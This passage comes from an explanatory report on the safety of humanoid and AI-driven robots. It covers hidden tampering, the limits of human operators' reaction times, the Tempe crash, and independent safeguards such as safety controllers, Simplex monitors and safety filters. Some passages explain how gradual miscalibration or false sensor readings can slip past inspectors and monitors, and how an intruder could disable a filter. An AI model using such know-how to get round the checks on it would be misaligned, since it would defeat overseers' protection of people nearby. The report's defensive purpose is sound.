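The centrifuges at Natanz often broke without any sabotage. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put the failure rate at up to ten percent a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. One controller in the earlier attack managed up to 984 centrifuges, so about eight might break in an ordinary month. If sabotage broke three more, the engineers would count 11, but if failures occur independently, chance alone would produce 11 or more in about one month in five. The attackers also seem to have avoided destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once, which would have made the cause much easier to find.

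A robot's owner faces the same difficulty. Humanoids already drop things and stumble, so a few more accidents may look like wear or an imperfect AI model. Feedback can also hide tampering, because the controller compensates for part of the change, as it did in the ABB arm.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a technician shifts the calibration of a shoulder by half a degree in the same direction at each of six services. Each shift moves the hand of a 0.6-metre arm by only about 5 millimetres, which might pass as a normal correction. After the sixth, the hand is about 3 centimetres off, which is enough to pour hot water beside a mug. An inspector who compares each value only with the previous one may never notice, so it is better to check it against the original factory value too.

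Comparing a robot with others of the same model may reveal that someone has tampered with it, unless the maker has made the same change to all of them.

Measurements that bypass the robot's own controller are more reliable. Langner notes that the staff at Natanz could have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. A technician could check a humanoid's wrist with a spirit level. If the display shows that the hand is level but the bubble is off-centre, someone needs to check the sensor and its calibration before the robot carries another kettle.

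## Can a human operator correct a fast failure in time?

Companies often rely on a human operator as the last safeguard, but many failures do not leave that person enough time to step in. An operator who sees a robot's arm swing the wrong way, for example, may have less than a second to react.

### The time budget

An operator can prevent harm only if five times add up to less than the time until the harm occurs:

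noticing + deciding + acting + signal delay + stopping time < time to harm

The first three make up the human reaction time, which *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) divides in the same way for people working near factory robots. Noticing typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and less if the stimulus is strong. In the model, the person then decides whether to press the stop button, and can err by ignoring a real threat or by stopping a safe movement.

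An operator who waits to be sure a movement is dangerous will stop fewer safe movements but react later to dangerous ones. Creative robots make it harder to decide when to intervene. A factory arm that leaves its usual path has probably malfunctioned, but a creative robot has no usual path, so a strange movement may only be a new way around a chair.

If a robot's hand is 0.5 metres from someone's face and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, the time to harm is half a second. The table compares three operators, using illustrative values. The human part of the first operator's response takes 0.25 seconds in total, which is typical of simple reaction tests, where people wait with a finger on a button for one expected signal.

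| | Expects this exact movement, finger on the button | Has to judge the movement, button within reach | Has to judge the movement by video from another city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.10 s | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Deciding | 0.05 s | 0.40 s | 0.40 s |
| Acting | 0.10 s | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
| Signal delay | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 0.30 s |
| Stopping time | 0.20 s | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Total | 0.46 s | 1.11 s | 1.40 s |
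| Distance the hand travels | 0.36 m | 1.01 m | 1.30 m |

The first operator stops the hand 14 centimetres from the face, and the other two are much too late. But the first case is unrealistic, because an operator who knew this movement was coming would have stopped the robot earlier.

*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in February 2024 in which dancers moved close to robot arms. Each arm had its own operator, whose only job was to press a red stop button. One operator was watching her robot intently, with her hand over the button, when the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards a dancer's legs. She pressed the button about two seconds later, when the arm was close to the dancer's thigh. This is a single incident, timed to the nearest second, and she may have waited on purpose to see whether the arm would turn away. Even so, she took several times as long as a simple reaction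 test would suggest.

Slowing the robot down gives people more time. *A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) recommended a maximum of 17 centimetres per second for work near an industrial robot without a dead-man switch, a control that stops the robot when the person lets go. The American standard at the time recommended 25. Beauchamp assumed that people would stay at least 20 to 30 centimetres away. The robot's arm takes 1.2 seconds to cross 20 centimetres at the lower speed and 0.8 seconds at the higher one. The hand in the example above moves about six times as fast as Beauchamp's limit.

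The machine's share of the response time also varies. *Athena* (2026), a paper on a rescue robot, reports 1,000 trials of a wireless emergency stop in each of five settings, including one through a building wall. In the worst case, the radio delay effectively doubled the human reaction time. Under normal conditions, the delay was no larger than the ordinary variation in people's reaction times.

Software can add a delay too. In an experiment in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018), people pressed a button to stop a robot arm before it crushed an egg. With a standard learning program, the arm stopped late by roughly the time the program spent learning. A program designed to react first almost eliminated this delay.

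A robot arm still needs time to slow down after it receives the stop command. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* explains that this time depends on the robot's settings, and gives separate results for different speeds, loads and arm extensions. An operator who has practised with the robot's hand empty may therefore misjudge how soon the robot will stop when carrying a full kettle.

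An operator has little more than a second to stop a humanoid from falling. In the earlier calculation, a stiff 1.3-metre robot that started with a lean of 5 degrees reached the ground in 1.1 seconds. The second operator in the table would press the stop button after 0.9 seconds, when the robot was already leaning by about 50 degrees. Cutting the power would not hold it up. To prevent the fall, the operator would have to choose a recovery step and control all the leg joints, which nobody can do with a stop button. A balance controller running at 1,000 updates a second would have sent 900 commands in the same time, and if it can't prevent the fall, a person almost certainly can't either.

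### How long people take to regain control of a car

Takeover time is the time from an alarm or visible fault to a human's first effective control action. The largest set of measurements comes from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

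The slowest average comes from a study in which drivers received a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. In urgent situations, such as when a collision was eight seconds away or less, the average was 2.25 seconds. That is a better comparison for a fast failure, but it is still more than four times the half-second in the robot hand example.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies. The table shows some of the differences.

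| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Some takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one* | 1.41 s shorter |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and people may react faster on a real road because the danger is real. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives an average reaction time of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The people in these cars were probably trained test drivers who expected to intervene, so ordinary owners may take longer.

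Average times also don't show how long the slowest people take. Liang and colleagues note that a few drivers usually take much longer than the rest, and a safeguard has to work for them too. The average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis is also probably somewhat too low, because studies left out drivers who never reacted.

The first control action does not end the danger either. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined recordings of drivers supervising assistance systems on real roads. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision, assuming neither vehicle changed speed, fell lower in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about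 1.2 seconds after the handover. The gap was already closing and braking takes time to work, so the drivers did not necessarily make matters worse.

These results apply only roughly to robots. Pressing a stop button is simpler than steering around an obstacle, so a robot operator with a hand on the button may react faster than a driver. But a driver has familiar controls and usually knows what a dangerous situation looks like. Someone supervising a humanoid may be across the room, and may have to work out which of its many joints has gone wrong. It seems safest to assume that an unprepared person will need one to several seconds to react. The effects of distraction and practice probably carry over to robots better than the exact times do.

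### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was relying on a human operator in the driver's seat to react. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

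| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that is not moving | Still looking down |
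| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alarm | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continues to hold back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has taken the wheel | Starts to steer left |

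The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The woman died.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as an object that had just appeared as she crossed the road.

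Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. But no alarm sounded when the delay began, and by the time one did, the operator had 0.2 seconds left, less than most people need to press a button they already have a finger on.

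The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 22 metres. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to start braking would have travelled another 30 metres in that time, and so would have had to notice the danger at least roughly 2.6 seconds before reaching the woman. With the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the driver would have needed about 3.8 seconds. An alarm at the first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, could have been early enough, but the software did not predict a collision at that point.

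The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so human reactions were not too slow in principle. The operator started steering about a second after she looked up, which is a fairly ordinary response time, but she had looked up too late.

Uber's rules required operators to watch the road and keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. But this operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

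### Why supervision gets harder as automation improves

The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in total. When an automated system nearly always works, the person watching it has little reason to expect a failure. The NTSB calls the resulting lack of attention "automation complacency".

Even people who try hard struggle to watch for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved in small, regular steps and to report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Someone who supervises a robot for an eight-hour shift has a similar task, but the important event may not occur for months.

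The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but expect a person to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. That person gets less practice because the machine does the routine work, and usually has to take over in abnormal conditions, which require more skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

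Suppose an operator works 2,000 hours a year with a robot that needs help once an hour. The operator will intervene about 2,000 times a year and will soon learn how the robot fails. If the robot becomes a thousand times more reliable, the operator will intervene only about twice a year, and almost every failure will be a surprise. The first takeover in a driving experiment was a similar surprise, and it took one second longer than the next.

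Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for a worn knee keeps the robot walking normally until it can no longer compensate. The operator then faces a sudden failure without having seen any earlier signs.

The operator may also not understand what is happening. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which parts of a complex system interact in ways that its operators cannot follow. Their example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion. They point out that a robot that only reports a malfunction can be easier to fix than one that gives a misleading explanation. An operator who receives false readings, whether from a fault or tampering, may run out of time before deciding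 what to do.

A robot system can become safer even if its operator gets worse at catching failures. Suppose a robot has 1,000 dangerous failures and its operator catches 90% of them, leaving 100. If a better version has ten such failures and a bored operator catches two, eight remain. But the improvement comes from the robot, and the company would be wrong to assume that the operator still catches 90%.

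### One person for many robots

Companies can save money by having each person supervise several robots. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes one person watching twenty or more delivery robots by camera and waiting for one to stall. If that person looks at each of 20 screens for two seconds, a full round takes 40 seconds. A fault that starts at a random moment then goes unseen for about 20 seconds on average, unless the robot raises an alarm.

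The 99.2% in the title refers to the route, and a stuck robot can take up a lot of time without moving, so robots may need help more than 0.8% of the time. If each of 20 robots needed help 0.8% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would need it at once only about 1% of the time. But their problems may not be independent, as Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut showed.

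Waymo's remote assistants answer requests instead of watching the vehicles continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They give advice that the driving software can reject, and they do not drive the cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception. Some staff in the United States could move a stopped car forward a short distance at 2 mph (3 km/h), though Waymo said it had used this ability only in training.

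This arrangement suits a car that can stop and wait for an answer. It does not help when the software fails to detect a fault, because the car then sends no request. A humanoid with a stuck joint sensor might not send one either.

The connection also takes time. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A picture has to reach the operator and a command has to travel back, so at 250 milliseconds each way the round trip takes half a second. Even if the operator reacted instantly, the command would arrive just as the robot's hand in the earlier example reached the face, and the arm would still need time to stop.

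*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares answers from seven developers of self-driving vehicles in the United States. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds and Zoox 333, while Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Tesla said its remote staff could drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, a car travels about 2.2 metres in half a second. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how busy those staff are.

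### Failures that people can catch

Many failures develop slowly enough for people to deal with them. A robot that wanders out of a shop at walking pace may take a minute to reach the road, and an employee can go after it. A passer-by can often free a delivery robot that is stuck on a pavement. *Expect the Unexpected* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2021) argues that robot makers should plan for this kind of help. In its example, an elderly woman's robot stops recognising obstacles in a shopping centre. She might lead it by the hand while an engineer examines the fault remotely, or a security guard might store it until a technician arrives. Such help depends on the design, because the guard has to be able to move the robot.

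Honig and Oron-Gilad also show a limit of this approach. If the robot starts a fire, it can alert an engineer, who can alert a manager, who can begin the company's emergency procedure. The fire may have spread by then, so people in the building have to act before the company does.

Engineers can also stop a faulty software update before it reaches every robot if the maker installs it gradually. Suppose the maker updates 100 of its 10,000 robots every hour. If the engineers notice the problem and stop the installation after three hours, only 300 robots have the fault. They can't limit the fault this way if the maker updates the whole fleet at once.

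People near a robot have an advantage over its operator, because they can step back without sending a signal or waiting for the motors to stop. An adult who sees a humanoid start to lean may get out of the way before it hits the ground, but a toddler, someone in a wheelchair or a person facing the other way may not. A startled person may also step into the robot's path.

Bystanders sometimes notice a robot's mistakes very early. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), researchers recorded the faces of five people while a robot made mistakes. On average, their expressions changed at almost the same moment the mistake became apparent, though the timing varied widely (standard deviation 2.2 seconds). Software that tried to detect the mistakes from these expressions took about six seconds, so the robot gained little from the early reactions.

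Intervening can also cause harm. An emergency stop may make a humanoid fall onto the person the operator wants to protect. Operators can also respond poorly when they hurry. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies of automated driving, found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and steering and moderately more crashes. Haste may not fully explain the crashes, because dangerous situations can cause both fast reactions and crashes.

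Remote staff can also give the wrong answer. The Markey report describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo's software could reject such advice but did not in this case.

The table gives typical cases. Its times are rough estimates because the same fault can be more urgent when someone is very close to the robot.

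| Failure | Time to harm | Can a person correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty sensor swings an arm towards someone nearby | Less than a second | Almost never |
| A humanoid loses its balance | About a second | No, but people nearby may get clear |
| An intruder sends false joint commands | Less than a second | Almost never, and the intruder may have locked the operator out |
| A robot carries a full kettle towards a child | Several seconds | Sometimes, if someone is watching and can reach the child or a suitable control |
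| A robot wanders off or blocks a corridor | Minutes | Usually, unless many robots do so at once or people need the exit |
| A bad update spreads in stages | Hours | Usually, if engineers monitor the first robots |
| Someone gradually shifts a joint's calibration | Weeks or months | Yes, if an inspector compares it with an independent measurement |

A failure can also develop slowly and then cause harm quickly. A technician may shift the calibration of a robot's wrist over several months, which gives an inspector time to discover the change. But if the robot then spills hot water, it happens in a second, and the person holding the mug has almost no time to react.

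## Which safeguards work without waiting for a human?

Because people often react too late, a robot needs protection that acts by itself, works faster than the failure, and is independent of whatever it guards. A checking program on the main computer may crash when the computer does. A stop command sent over Wi-Fi may never arrive if an intruder has blocked the connection, and a speed limit in an ordinary settings file won't stop a technician who can edit the file.

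### A separate safety controller

A safety controller is a small, simple computer that runs beside the main one. It reads its own sensors, compares the readings with fixed limits, and can override or block the main computer's commands.

In the earlier example, a stuck shoulder sensor brought the robot's hand to 5 metres per second within 0.2 seconds. Suppose a safety controller has a second sensor on that joint and stops the arm if the hand exceeds 0.25 metres per second:

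1. The hand passes the limit after 0.01 seconds.
2. The controller needs another 0.02 seconds to detect this and apply a brake. By then the hand is moving at 0.75 metres per second.
3. If the brake is as strong as the motor was, the hand stops 0.03 seconds later.

The hand moves just over 2 centimetres in total. If the safety controller had used the stuck sensor too, it would have measured no movement and done nothing.

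The third generation of Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell whenever communication with the controller failed, as Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains. The company therefore moved the controller on board. It also added a category 1 stop, which lets Digit come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

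Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's onboard controller meets "performance level d". Under the ISO 13849 standard, a safety function at this level must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate that rate from the reliability of the parts and the layout of the circuits, because operating experience builds up too slowly. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) puts Digit's total operating time at more than 65,000 hours. Even if no safety function had failed dangerously in that time, this would only rule out rates above about one failure per 22,000 hours, at 95% confidence.

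Agility kept all its earlier robots behind barriers when people might be at risk, but it designed Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, to work near people without barriers. The robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and it stops or sits down if necessary. It also has an independent safety controller, according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). The first customers will not get the robot until mid-2027, so there is no field evidence yet on how well the system protects people.

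Digit 5 detects people with a computer from the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA, this computer has a "safety island", a physically isolated section with its own inputs and outputs, power supply and clock. The island should keep running if the main section crashes, but both sections ultimately depend on the robot's battery. If the battery disconnects, the legs lose power too, so even a safety controller with its own backup supply can't make the robot sit down.

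Detecting a person is also much harder than measuring a joint. If the training images contained few people crouching behind boxes, every copy of the detector may miss them, which is a systematic fault in the safeguard. NVIDIA's software checks for blocked cameras, failing light and images unlike the training data, and returns the machine to a more cautious mode if it finds any. These checks help with bad images, but the detector can also miss someone in a good image.

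False stops are a problem too. NVIDIA describes driverless forklifts that mistake a trailer's walls for obstacles and slow to a crawl. Its solution is to switch off the forklift's onboard protection as long as warehouse cameras detect nobody in the loading area. The forklift can then work at full speed, but if the cameras miss a worker, the onboard protection won't be on to protect them.

### A simple controller in reserve

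A safety controller with fixed limits cannot do much more than stop the robot. The Simplex architecture adds a second way of controlling it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as an AI model, which nobody has proved safe;
- a simple safe controller, which may be slow or clumsy but which engineers can analyse thoroughly;
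- a monitor, which decides which of them controls the robot.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the robot back to safety. Engineers call the set of states from which it can do so the controller's region of attraction. Suppose a simple balance controller can recover a 1.3-metre humanoid toppling forward only if it leans no more than 6 degrees. With the time constant of 0.30 seconds calculated earlier, the lean grows by about 18% in 50 milliseconds. If switching takes that long, the monitor must start the switch at about 5.1 degrees so that the simple controller takes over before the lean exceeds 6 degrees.

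Simplex mainly protects against systematic faults in the complex controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Simplex is meant to limit what the AI may do, because nobody can yet fully verify a realistic AI-driven system. Engineers only have to prove that the monitor and the simple controller are correct, which is a much smaller job.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applied this arrangement to a robot that followed a path under a learned controller. The robot stayed within the planned 0.9 metres of the path. After each switch, however, the simple controller had to run for at least 12.45 seconds, so the robot lost much of the benefit of the learned controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tries to reduce this loss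 by choosing among several simple controllers. In tests, a physical robot stayed safe when researchers deliberately introduced faults.

Both projects dealt with path following, which is far easier than keeping a humanoid upright. A humanoid's region of attraction is smaller and changes with every step and with heavy loads. The arrangement also fails if the monitor relies on a wrong measurement. If it calculates a lean of 2 degrees when the robot is leaning by 8, it will leave the AI in control until the robot falls.

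### Limits on distance, speed and force

When a person approaches, the safety controller has to act early enough for the robot to stop before they meet. Engineers calculate the necessary distance with the formula:

S = K × T + C

K is the person's approach speed, T is the total time until the machine has stopped, and C is an allowance for parts of the body that get closer before the sensor detects them. Safety engineers commonly use 1.6 metres per second for a walking person. If the sensor needs 0.10 seconds, the controller 0.05 and the motors 0.35, T is 0.5 seconds. With an allowance of 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm, the result is:

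S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.65 metres

This assumes that the robot stays in one place. If it is walking towards the person, the designer has to add the distance it covers before it stops. A humanoid may also need much longer than 0.35 seconds to stop safely. If it takes 1.5 seconds to kneel, S rises to about 3.5 metres, and more if the robot could fall towards the person while kneeling. Such a robot would hardly ever be allowed to move in a small kitchen.

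If the robot has to work closer than this, it can limit its force instead. Hamrikova and colleagues describe tests by the German Aerospace Center in which a robot arm with a screwdriver, knife or needle struck lamb tissue, artificial skin and, in some controlled trials, a human arm. The tools penetrated deep into soft tissue without collision detection, but the researchers observed no injuries when the robot's force and speed were limited.

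The tool still matters, because the same force does more damage on a smaller area. A push of 100 newtons produces 2 newtons per square centimetre through a flat palm of 50 square centimetres, and 1,000 through a blade edge of 0.1 square centimetres. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021) notes that a slow robot with little force can still cause harm, depending on its tool. The current industrial standard, ISO 10218:2025, accordingly no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and applies the word "collaborative" only to a particular use of a robot that someone has checked.

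In Moscow, a chess-playing robot arm broke a seven-year-old's finger during a tournament. The supplier said the arm had force limiting and should have stopped on contact. Hamrikova and colleagues attribute the accident to an inadequate risk assessment, a rigid gripper and a lack of sensors to detect a person. The arm's specified force limit therefore didn't make the whole installation safe for a child.

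A speed limit also reduces the energy of a collision, which depends on the square of the speed, so an arm at half speed carries a quarter as much. But limits on the arms don't reduce the energy of a fall. Digit 5 is nearly 1.8 metres tall and weighs 129 kg, and in the simple falling-rod model used earlier, it would release about 1,100 joules, five times as much as the 35 kg robot.

### Safety filters for AI-driven robots

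Robots that choose their own movements need limits that adapt to their surroundings. A safety filter takes each movement command from the AI model and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot clear of obstacles. Many filters use a rule called a control barrier function, which in its simplest form is:

approach speed ≤ α × remaining distance

If α is 2 per second, a hand may approach a glass at up to 0.4 metres per second when it is 20 centimetres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second when it is 5 centimetres away. In theory, the hand gets ever closer to the glass without touching it.

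*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) and *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) both put safety filters around the vision-language-action model π0.5 without retraining it.

| Test | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, simulation: collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Agarwal, simulation: task done without collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |
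| Agarwal, real arm: contact with the hazard | 11 of 16 trials | 3 of 16 trials |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation: collision | 76.9% | 8.8% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation: task done without collision | 18.3% | 52.1% |

The two sets of results are not directly comparable because Agarwal's simulated hazards moved in most tests, while those in Wilkinson and colleagues' simulations stood still. There were few real-arm trials, but chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 90 experiments.

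Agarwal's filter covered the gripper, wrist and forearm, but not the elbow or upper arm. When it found no movement that satisfied all its rules, it carried out the AI's original command, so it offered no protection in some of the most difficult situations. A robot arm on a stand should stop instead. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter cannot avoid obstacles that its sensors never detect, or ones that approach faster than the arm can move away. It also reduced overall task success from 49.5% to 39% in one group of tasks, partly because the robot kept trying to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch.

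A filter also has to run fast enough. In demonstrations on a real robot arm by Wilkinson and colleagues, the AI model produced new plans 10 times a second, while the filter checked the movement 150 times a second. *Layered Safety* (2026) reports that a filter planning several steps ahead failed all ten trials with a moving obstacle on a robot dog because it updated too rarely. Combining it with a fast filter worked better than using either filter alone, including on a Unitree G1 humanoid with a ball rolling towards it at 1.1 metres per second.

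Filters that judge danger from camera images work less well. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), learned filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on a grasping task and a wiping task when the filters had only images instead of exact obstacle positions.

On a humanoid, a safety filter also has to check the commands that actually go to the joints. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter on a real G1 that changes the commanded walking speed and direction but leaves the joints to Unitree's own controller. It can steer the robot around a person, but it can't correct a leg that moves wrongly. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) shows the same weakness in simulation. Researchers corrected a movement so that the robot's arms would not collide, but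 the lower-level controller did not follow it exactly, and the arms collided anyway.

These filters address mistakes by the AI model. Most share its sensors, and Agarwal's ran on the same laptop processor. A broken camera could mislead both the model and the filter, and an intruder with root access could switch the filter off, so the robot still needs a separate safety controller underneath.

### Light and soft construction

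Padding and low weight work without sensors, software or power. They reduce the force of a collision whether it results from a worn part, a programming mistake, a hacker or a technician.

For a simple collision, the peak force is approximately:

F = v × √(m × k)

Here v is the speed, m the moving mass and k the stiffness of the contact. A 4 kg arm moving at 1 metre per second produces a force of about 550 newtons when it strikes something with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. Soft padding with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre reduces this to about 140 newtons. Halving the arm's mass instead would reduce the force by only 29%.

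The padding in this example has to compress by almost 3 centimetres. If the padding is thinner, the hard structure underneath strikes the person. Padding also does little against trapping, because a strong arm can slowly crush a hand through foam. Light robots can usually lift less. Soft robots are harder to test because their movement depends on what they touch, as Devitt and colleagues explain.

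### Crouch, step back or fall

If a two-legged robot can't safely switch off, its safety controller needs other commands. The table shows the main options.

| Situation | Possible command | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| A person comes too close | Stop walking, then crouch or sit | Legs, joint sensors and balance controller |
| An arm fails near a person | Freeze the arm and step back | Legs, balance and clear floor behind the robot |
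| The robot can no longer stay upright | Fall in a controlled way | Motor power and most of the joints |
| The battery disconnects | None | Only padding and low weight can help |

Crouching makes a later fall less dangerous. If a 35 kg robot lowers its centre of mass from 65 to 40 centimetres, the energy it can release by falling drops from about 220 to 140 joules. Stepping back gives a person room, but the robot needs to detect whether someone else is behind it.

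Researchers have measured controlled falls on real hardware. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two neural networks for the G1. One uses the robot's tilt and joint movements to predict when a fall is unavoidable. The other then takes over, pulls in the legs and turns the body so that sturdy parts reach the ground before the head and hands. They trained the predictor on 65,536 simulated sequences, in which falls had causes such as pushes, slips, delays and faulty sensors.

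In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 4,036 newtons when the walking controller kept running, 3,138 newtons when the joints only resisted movement passively, and 1,279 newtons with SafeFall. The head or hands hit something in 99%, 56% and 0.7% of falls, respectively. On a real G1, peak impulse, which combines the force and duration of an impact, fell from 367.1 newton-seconds with passive resistance to 286.1 with SafeFall. This 22% reduction was much smaller than the reduction in simulated contact force but close to the 18% reduction in simulated impulse.

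A humanoid robot that goes limp when it falls fares worse than one that responds actively. In simulations for *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), robots with no joint torque did worst on all three measures of damage. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) also found that limp robots had the highest accelerations and joint forces.

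SafeFall gives about 0.41 seconds of warning and wrongly classifies 0.06% of stable states as falls. The predictor makes 50 checks a second, so if that rate applied to every check in ordinary use, the robot would throw itself to the ground almost twice a minute. The actual rate should be much lower, because the test data came from robots that the researchers had deliberately disturbed, and the real G1 had no false alarms in controlled push tests. A more sensitive version gave 0.70 seconds of warning but raised the false alarm rate to 0.16%.

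SafeFall works reliably only on nearly flat ground, so it is little help on a staircase. Meng and colleagues also had to retrain the predictor for a different walking controller. A maker that updates the walking software without retraining the predictor could disable the safeguard on every robot at once.

All these tests measured damage to the robot. But a robot that stretches out an arm to protect its head as it falls may hit a bystander. *FAITH* (2026) comes closer to protecting people. Its filter helps a G1 regain its balance after a push without touching a marked area. If no safe movement is left, the filter aims to minimise predicted harm. The robot avoided boxes in demonstrations, but the researchers did not measure possible injuries. The laser scanner updated only ten times a second, so a child moving at 1 metre per second would cover 10 centimetres between scans.

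### Keeping people from disabling the safeguards

The safeguards above respond to a dangerous movement whatever its cause. They protect against intrusion and deliberate misadjustment only if the person tampering with the robot can't also change the safeguards. The table lists measures that hinder such changes or help reveal them.

| Measure | Causes it mainly addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
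| Signed software | Intrusion, unapproved changes and damaged files | Someone steals the key or signs a harmful release |
| Staged updates | Systematic faults | The fault is too rare to appear in the first robots |
| Separated networks | Intrusion | A service laptop connects the networks again |
| Limits fixed in hardware | All four, but only for the quantity they limit | The limit is too high to protect people or too low for the robot to balance |
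| Tamper-evident logs | Deliberate misadjustment and intrusion | Nobody reads them, or they contain false measurements |

When a robot with signed software starts, each program checks the signature of the next one, beginning with a small program that nobody can overwrite. The check should also reject old releases, because an intruder could otherwise install a genuine earlier version with a known flaw.

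A staged update must run on a small group of robots for long enough to reveal rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 hours of operation, or about once an hour across a fleet of 10,000 robots. If the maker tries the release on 100 robots for a day, they will run for 2,400 hours and have only a 21% chance of revealing the fault. Raising that chance to 95% would take about twelve and a half days.

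Devitt and colleagues argue that frequent updates make slow, one-off certification impractical and suggest automated checks that continue during use. A maker can reduce the problem by keeping the safety controller's software small and separate, so that weekly updates to the AI model don't change the code that limits the robot's movements.

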